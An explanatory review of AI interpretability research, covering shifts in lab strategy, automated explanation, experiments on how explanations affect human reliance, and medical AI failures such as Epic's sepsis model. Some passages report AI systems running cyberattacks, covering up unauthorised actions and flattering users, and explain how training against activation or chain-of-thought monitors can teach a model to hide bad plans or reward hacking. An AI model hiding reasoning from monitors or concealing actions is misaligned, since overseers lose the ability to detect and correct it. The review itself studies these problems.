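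The researchers obtained this direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that simple methods can outperform complex ones. Discovering that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading did not require understanding most of the model. The 8% figure is less certain because changing a model's activations can have side effects, which may have caused some of the bad behavior. Smith and colleagues consider this the main difficulty in such work.

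The announcement is therefore evidence both that full explanation was going badly and that partial explanation had become useful. It is much weaker evidence that full explanation is impossible. Smith and colleagues want research to produce benefits within about ten years, and they give special weight to the chance that AI will match human abilities within two to five years. A team with those priorities would drop a project that would take 20 years, even if it was sure to succeed. They say that they cannot rule out the ambitious approach and that others may reasonably continue it.

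### Anthropic's change of plan

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. For most of its history, the team had tried to break models into understandable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now favors research likely to help with safety within 18 months, and studies that describe a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components.

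His reasons are based more on need than on disappointment. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. They may not be able to answer these questions from outputs alone, especially now that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

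Anthropic's change is stronger evidence than DeepMind's that partial explanation has become useful, because Anthropic now relies on it to investigate actual incidents. The change also makes full explanation seem somewhat less likely. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Anthropic might have kept prioritizing that work if it had been close to succeeding.

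The two decisions are not independent evidence, since the teams read each other's work and DeepMind's main example of success came from Anthropic. The decisions may also make the pessimistic forecast come true, because if the largest teams stop trying to explain whole models, progress will slow whether or not the goal was achievable. Some researchers have become more hopeful about understanding whole networks, notably Cammarata, as a result of his work on neurons.

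### Reasons to expect a wider gap

In June 2026 *Science* published an editorial, "A narrowing window to understand AI", by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. They identify three trends that make AI harder to understand, as summarized by 刘 (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*:

- AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems, in a process that people cannot easily follow.
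- AI systems interact with one another in large groups, where their communication may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning.
- AI agents are learning about human behavior so quickly that they may come to understand people better than people understand them.

A neural network designed by AI is not necessarily harder to read than one designed by engineers, because people don't choose the parameters in either case, and anyone with access can still study the code that defines the network's layout. But people could lose the reasoning behind the design. An engineer can usually say why a layer or a training step is there, which helps researchers guess where a fault came from.

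Interaction between systems adds a new problem, because a plan can emerge from the messages agents exchange without any single agent having represented all of it. Among 100 agents, 4,950 pairs might exchange messages. Tools that explain one model's activations were not built to find a plan spread across several agents.

People could become worse at judging explanations because AI systems are gaining more information about them, although this information does not make the models more opaque. Horvitz and West warn that AI outputs may increasingly match what people expect instead of what is true, and that people may become less curious and skeptical. An AI system that has detailed information about a reader can write an explanation that the reader will find convincing. However, researchers can sometimes see what a model has inferred about someone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural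 language autoencoders (NLAs) could reveal what a model had inferred about a user's gender.

The labor required is a more immediate reason for pessimism. Suppose a model contains a million circuits, fewer than Amodei expects, and an expert needs two hours to understand each one. The work would take two million hours, or 1,000 years for one person working full time. A company could hire 1,000 experts and finish in a year, but by then it would have released newer models. Models that are interpretable by design would avoid much of this work, but Smith and colleagues saw no sign that the techniques for building them would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

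Models may also become harder to inspect, as has already happened with their written reasoning, but this does not imply that their activations are becoming less readable. When a model reasons without writing, more of its reasoning has to happen in its activations, so a good tool may reveal more there. However, if developers reward a model whenever a monitor detects nothing suspicious in its activations, the model could learn to represent bad plans in a form the monitor misses. Similarly, rewarding written reasoning that shows no sign of reward hacking can teach a model to hide it.

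### AI systems that do the explaining

The strongest argument that explanation can catch up is that AI can do interpretability research itself. Each generation of models would then be better at the research, so explanation would improve along with the models. A company can also run a thousand copies of a model at once instead of hiring a thousand expensive experts.

AI is already helping to explain models. Anthropic used AI to label the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a job that would have taken people far too long. Smith and colleagues report that some investigations of models are now systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. In Shone and Dunlap's study, a Claude agent picked out relevant neurons by reading descriptions of them and the passages that activated them most. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a large scale.

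Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for such work. Amodei points out that some lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions, because the law requires an explanation, and he planned to make interpretability a selling point for Anthropic. The startup Goodfire sells interpretability research, so it has a financial interest in optimism about the field, but its *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a good example of the demand. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users.

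Even so, labeling millions of features is not enough to understand a model. An accurate description of every neuron would be too long for anyone to read, so AI systems would have to find the few facts that matter and present them in a way people can learn from.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess can test whether people can learn from a system far better than they are. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked in its network for ideas that human players might not know, and tried to teach those ideas to four leading grandmasters.

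They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered both a good continuation and a worse one. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the good continuation scored higher. That direction might correspond to a strategic idea, such as giving up a piece now for better-placed pieces many moves later.

Many candidate ideas would have been useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To test whether an idea could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this student chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions. To test whether the idea was new, they compared how well patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's games could account for it, and kept the ideas that AlphaZero's games explained better.

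The grandmasters then went through three stages:

1. They tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the ideas.
2. They studied AlphaZero's own moves and calculations.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

All four did better in the third stage than in the first, although they had to work out the ideas from the examples, with no description in words. This is good evidence that a superhuman system can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn, which counts against the view that whatever makes such systems superior must be beyond human understanding.

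The study tested only four grandmasters, however. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Because the researchers had selected ideas that a student network could learn, the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

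Chess is also unusually easy to check. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's move can play out the alternatives and use a strong chess program to evaluate the result. There is no comparable way to check a language model's explanation of why it recommended a business plan, or its statement about whether it is hiding something.

### Models as teachers

A language model could go further than AlphaZero by adapting its teaching to each student. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) call this agentic interpretability in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would talk with a person, track what that person understands, and choose its explanations accordingly. They compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on how much the student learns.

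This would turn the imbalance that worries Horvitz and West into an advantage, since a model that understands people well can teach them well. It could also use that understanding to mislead them, which makes the approach a poor way to find out whether a model is lying. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive. It could still help a biologist learn why a model expects a protein to fold in a certain way, because laboratory experiments can test what the model teaches.

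### Who checks the explanations

The same problem affects any plan to automate interpretability. Suppose a company's AI agents write 1,000 explanations a day and 80% of them are correct. Five people who can each check 20 explanations a day will get through 100. If the company uses the other 900 unchecked, about 180 of them will be wrong and nobody will know which.

Checking a random 100 is still useful for estimating the overall error rate, to within about eight percentage points. But it is a poor way to find the one explanation that matters most. If just one of the day's explanations concerns a dangerous hidden motive, there is a 90% chance that the sample will not include it.

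The company could have a second AI system check all 1,000 explanations. If the checker rejects 90% of the false ones and none of the true ones, it will accept 820, of which 20 (2.4%) are false. But a checker trained in much the same way as the system that wrote the explanations may make the same mistakes. If it rejects only 30% of the false explanations, 140 of the 940 it accepts (15%) will be false. The benefit of automated checking therefore depends heavily on whether the two systems make different mistakes.

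Experiments are a better check on an explanation than a second opinion. Smith and colleagues recommend turning an explanation into a prediction that could fail. For example, if a single direction in the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. If one detail of a prompt caused a deceptive answer, deleting it should change the answer. Computers can run thousands of such tests, and the results do not depend on how persuasive the explanation is or who wrote it.

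This makes the automation argument much stronger for some explanations than for others. Researchers can often test an explanation of one specific behavior quickly, even if it took a long search to find. They have no quick test for the claim that a model has no hidden motives, because no finite set of experiments covers every situation the model might meet. Developers can estimate how often an automated investigation misses flaws by trying it on models with planted ones, but the estimate will be too low if natural flaws are harder to find.

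Agents rewarded for passing a test may also learn to pass it without explaining anything. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model thinks something as explicit as "I should lie now". The detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such lies and still miss strategic deception. Someone has to notice that the benchmark is too easy and design a harder one. If an AI system does this, people will need a way to check its work too. Outside researchers can do some of the checking if they have the tools, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made NLAs for several open models.

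## Experiments and surveys on how explanations affect trust

Researchers can often test an explanation, but a doctor, a loan officer or someone asking a chatbot a question usually has to accept or reject an output without such tests. Many experiments have compared people's decisions with and without explanations. The explanations often did little to help people reject wrong answers, and sometimes led people to accept more wrong answers.

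### How more trust can lead to worse results

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. For each case, a user either accepts the AI's answer or works the case out alone. Working alone, the user is right 70% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85 | 89 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Cases worked out alone | 9 | 2 |
| Correct on average | 85 + 0.7 × 9 = 91.3 | 89 + 0.7 × 2 = 90.4 |

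With explanations, the user accepts 98 answers instead of 91 but gets fewer cases right. A developer who measured trust by acceptance would count this as a success.

The user would have solved 70% of these cases alone, so each extra right answer they accept adds only 0.3 of a correct case on average, and each extra wrong answer they accept removes 0.7. The explanations therefore added 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 correct cases and removed 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

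Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. In the example, explanations cut underreliance from 5 of the 90 right answers to 1 but raised overreliance from 6 of the 10 wrong answers to 9. Appropriate reliance requires both to be low, so an experiment has to count them separately.

The result also depends on how accurate the user is. If the user were right only 30% of the time when working alone, the same change in behavior would raise average accuracy from 87.7% to 89.6%. Accepting every answer would do even better, at 90%. Higher accuracy with explanations therefore doesn't prove that they helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

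### Readable models and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people rely more appropriately on a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York City apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions of the model gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

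In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable model and its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-variable black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because it outperformed the participants on ordinary apartments.

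The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the weight that caused it was on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

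Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights had also corrected errors better in the third experiment, in which everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model. That experiment measured how far people moved toward the model's prediction:

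weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The readable two-variable model and the eight-variable black box influenced people about equally by this measure too.

People's stated confidence in the model did not always match how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the readable two-variable model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-variable black box, but their estimates were just as far from the model's. A questionnaire alone would therefore have recorded more trust in the readable model. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear in the second experiment.

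These experiments used members of the public and an easy subject, so they don't show that a trained loan officer would gain nothing from a readable model. They also tested only whether readability helps people who are making one estimate after another. Experts who have time to study a readable model can find dangerous patterns in it before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia case showed.

### When the AI is no better than the user

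Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. These are three of the results they collected:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
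| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case, people did better with the AI than on their own, but worse than the AI alone. They resemble the user who is right 30% of the time, and anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher. For the law questions, it was a short written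 argument. Participants earned money for each correct answer. On the reviews, they could also earn a bonus for scores too high to reach by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answer gave 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out.

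The book reviews were an exception, as explaining the AI's answer improved performance by 5% on the ones the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to be more careful.

The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in uncertain cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer helps only if the user can find a better one. Even so, 70% of participants who saw the best version of these explanations for the beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

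This is a demanding test because it compares explanations with confidence scores, which already give people some indication of when to be careful. Explanations might do better when compared with an answer alone. But confidence scores are usually easy to provide, so explanations are worth the trouble only if they add something beyond the scores.

### Mazes in which people can see the error

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people overrely on AI partly because checking its output takes effort, and that an explanation will reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking that much easier. Reading an explanation of a short text, for instance, can take about as much effort as reading the text.

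They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

Explanations reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With explanations, people also solved more of the large mazes correctly. Following a highlighted path saves a lot of work in a large maze but little in a small one.

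The form of the explanation also affected how much people overrelied. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it.

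In a further experiment with 114 people, participants also overrelied less on the AI when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Checking the AI's answer may not have seemed worth the effort for the smaller prize. If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always leads to the right exit, accepting its answer without checking earns an average of 40 cents when the prize is 50 cents, so checking adds an average of 10 cents. When the prize is one cent, checking adds an average of only a fifth of a cent.

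This is the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were an unusually favorable test. The explanation always revealed the error, and anyone who looked closely could be certain that a path through a wall was wrong. Most explanations of real models don't reveal errors this clearly. A list of influential words or a set of SHAP scores can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer without containing anything visibly wrong.

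### Clinicians and a biased model

Readers may also miss a clue in an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues studied this with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

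Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of AI. The researchers used an ordinary model for some patients and a model they had made systematically biased for others. Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Seeing the biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

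The 4.4-point gain comes from a comparison with no AI, so it doesn't show what the explanations contributed. The result for the biased model is more informative. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that that model's explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A careful reader could have used this to find the bias, much as researchers used saliency maps to find text markers in chest X-rays.

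The clinicians had a harder job than those researchers or the people solving mazes. A path through a wall clearly breaks the rules of the puzzle, but if a model uses bone density, that might be a useful signal that doctors don't know about. The clinicians saw only a few cases, and nobody had told them that the model had failed at other hospitals. They also judged written cases instead of treating patients. In a real hospital, they might have checked more carefully or had even less time.

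### What the pooled results show

Individual experiments differ so much that it helps to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means the two averages differ by 6.4 points.

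On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone, with a g of −0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
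| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to study explanations less and focus on other things, such as how to divide work between people and AI. The results justify doubt that adding an explanation to just any AI system will improve decisions, but they are weaker evidence that explanations never help. The table mostly compares different experiments, which used different tasks and people, and an average near zero could hide a benefit on large mazes and harm elsewhere. The results varied enormously, and the researchers had too few studies to tell which combinations of conditions mattered.

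Two years later, the same researchers built a system that uses AI agents to find new experiments and extract their results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Overall, much as in the earlier analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

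This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The link could still be misleading, since experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. One would also expect this link if explanations simply made people follow a stronger AI more often, which is how the user who was right 30% of the time gained from them in the example above. The paper reports no similar link when the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI. Such a link would have been better evidence that explanations helped people combine their own judgment with the AI's.

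The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. When a second AI system rechecked 30 decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, it agreed with 83% of them. It disagreed with the rest because it could not access the full text.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models usually add reasons to their answers, such as a paragraph on why it is or isn't legal to collect rainwater in Colorado. This text, which people often call an explanation, is an argument for the answer and, like a chain of thought, may not reflect how the model reached it.

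Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how explanations from language models affect people's reliance on them. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. Others asked it for sources, or trusted it less when it contradicted itself.

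The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This side effect is serious when the explained answer is wrong, because a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

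People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding is less certain, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately. But it fits the results from the mazes, since readers can see this kind of error for themselves. As language models get better at writing, their wrong answers may contain fewer contradictions, and readers would then lose one of the few warnings that worked.

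Sources can help because they let people check the claim against something the model didn't write. They help less if they are irrelevant or don't support the answer, or if nobody opens them. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, people using a search tool based on a language model rarely clicked on its sources.

### When explanations help

In these experiments, explanations worked best when they made errors easy to check for and recognize, as the highlighted maze path did. The apartment model's weights were accurate, but readers still had to notice that the number of bathrooms was unusual and work out how it affected the price. The clinicians could see what the model relied on, but had to judge for themselves whether it was relevant.

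The user also needs enough knowledge to do better after rejecting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that tested AI systems of equal accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could apparently also tell when the AI had misidentified one. On hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, and their interventions made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across experiments. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of -0.54).

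This makes explanations less useful as a safeguard on the most capable systems. As models outperform people at more tasks, there will be fewer tasks on which users can do better by working a case out alone. Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves, but they had time to study them and could test the alternatives on a board. Someone who has two minutes to accept or reject a diagnosis doesn't have that time or a way to test the alternatives.

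Higher accuracy also makes checking less worthwhile. If the prize for a correct answer is 50 cents and the AI is right 99% of the time, checking is worth at most half a cent on average. A sensible user will then rarely read the explanations and will miss most of the remaining errors. If those errors are serious, as in medicine, the organization using the AI has to give people the time and a reason to check, since they will usually find nothing wrong.

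Making people think before they see the AI's answer can also help. Estimating prices in advance seems to have helped participants correct the apartment model. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study of "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait to see an AI's explanation. These reduced overreliance but also reduced people's use of correct answers. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that picks the design its customers prefer may choose badly.

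Most of these studies used crowdworkers, made-up AI systems or tasks that took minutes. People who use the same model every day may learn its weaknesses, with or without explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason to be careful about applying these results to professionals.

### Accuracy or interpretability

Explanations may matter to people even if they don't improve decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this question, with 2,475 participants who had no special expertise. In one, 170 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. In representative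 samples from the United States and Britain, the average across all uses was about 3.7, where 3 meant "moderately important".

People rated interpretability as more important when a decision had serious consequences or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. Their ratings hardly depended on the AI's accuracy. Even for a system that was right 90% of the time, the average rating was above 3.7.

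Nussberger and colleagues asked a representative US sample of 1,344 people to choose a position on a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. The average position was on the side of accuracy. The preference for accuracy grew when the stakes were high, even though people had said that interpretability mattered most in those cases.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Someone waiting for a diagnosis may care most that it is correct and still want to know the reasons for it. The preference was also mild, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. And the slider presented a choice hardly anyone faces, because nobody would use an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well they understood it. For many tabular datasets, the real choice is between a black box and a readable model that is slightly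 less accurate. The answers don't show whether people would give up one percentage point of accuracy for a model a doctor could read.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK that gave people more realistic choices and more time. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, which differed in accuracy and explainability, in two medical situations and two others. They preferred accuracy in the medical situations. In the others, they considered explainability at least as important as accuracy, partly because people who know the reasons for a decision can learn from it and do better next time.

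Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but the juries suggest a benefit of explanations that the slider did not capture. An explanation can tell a rejected job applicant what to change, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. For that purpose, the explanation has to be faithful to the model, or the applicant will change the wrong thing.

### Rising use and falling trust

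Since the Nussberger studies, chatbots have made AI part of ordinary life. A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people had come to trust AI less and worry about it more while they used it more.

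These figures show that people sometimes use AI they don't trust. They may use a chatbot because it saves time, because their employer expects it or because they can check the results themselves. Drafting an email with AI carries little risk, so it requires little trust.

The survey can't separate opacity from the other possible causes of the fall in trust. The language models that became popular in these years are among the hardest to explain, but people also saw more of AI's mistakes and heard more about fake images, fraud and threats to jobs. Trust might have fallen just as much if researchers had been able to explain every model completely. A person who loses trust in a chatbot after it invents a court case may be reacting to the false answer, and explaining which neurons produced that answer would not correct it.

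Comparing people within a survey doesn't show whether a lack of understanding causes distrust. People who say they don't understand AI could trust it less for that reason, but people who dislike AI may also avoid learning about it, and people with little experience of technology may both understand and trust it less. A person's impression that a model is opaque is also weak evidence that it is. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for giving Covid-19 vaccines to administrators before frontline health workers, although the algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

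To find out whether opacity causes distrust, researchers have to vary opacity and keep everything else the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with a model that predicted apartment prices, and hiding its weights did not make people follow it less. But Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided an AI that recommended jokes if it seemed opaque to them, even when they knew it chose jokes better than humans did. The effect of opacity probably depends on the task and on what else people know about the system, but a question about trust in "AI" in general covers tasks as different as recommending jokes and deciding parole.

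## Explanation and failure in deployed systems

Researchers have traced several failures of deployed AI systems to their likely causes. For each failure, we can ask what explanation people had at the time and whether a better explanation would have exposed the fault sooner than better testing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

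In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, add that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. For 1,000 patients, these figures imply roughly the following:

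| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The model was a penalized logistic regression, although its failure looks like a typical black-box failure. It computed a weighted sum of facts about the patient and converted the sum into a risk, which makes it one of the easiest kinds of model to read. Epic treated the model as proprietary, so any difficulty outsiders had in seeing how it worked came more from secrecy than from complexity.

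*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three likely causes of the poor results, one of which is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a score that rises afterwards. A list of the model's variables and weights would have shown that it used antibiotics, and a doctor could have objected, much as experts objected to the asthma effect in the pneumonia model.

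An explanation of the model's computation would not have revealed the other two causes. One was in how Epic developed and tested the model, comparing its predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. The other was that the model transferred poorly to new hospitals, and the way to discover that is to test it there.

Testing was the more direct way to expose the fault. An explanation could have made a doctor suspicious, but it could not have shown that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Michigan's researchers could measure that by comparing the model's scores with patient records. Many hospitals adopt sepsis models without testing them this way on their own patients.

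### A better model that is harder to read

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
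| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site. Epic had also corrected the earlier problems with labels and predictors, and all four systems had adjusted version 2 to local data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability on accuracy. It still shows that a less readable model can be the safer choice when developers have fixed known faults and tested the result.

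The new version still needs local testing. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study gave clear evidence that it failed.

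### What the public can learn about medical AI

Hospitals that used the sepsis model had the records they needed to test it, but a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI device has to rely more on published evidence. By December 5, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled devices. For most of them, the maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

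Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 devices. They linked 34 to registered trials and found peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In radiology, which accounts for 78% of the devices, 3 of 1,059 had a registered trial.

The search relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries and an automated search of medical publications, so it may have missed some trials. The FDA also has unpublished safety information, but doctors and patients can't use it to decide whether to trust a device.

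The FDA's public summaries often omit basic facts about testing:

- According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 95.5% of devices did not report the demographic characteristics of the people in their studies, and 91.3% did not report an assessment of bias.
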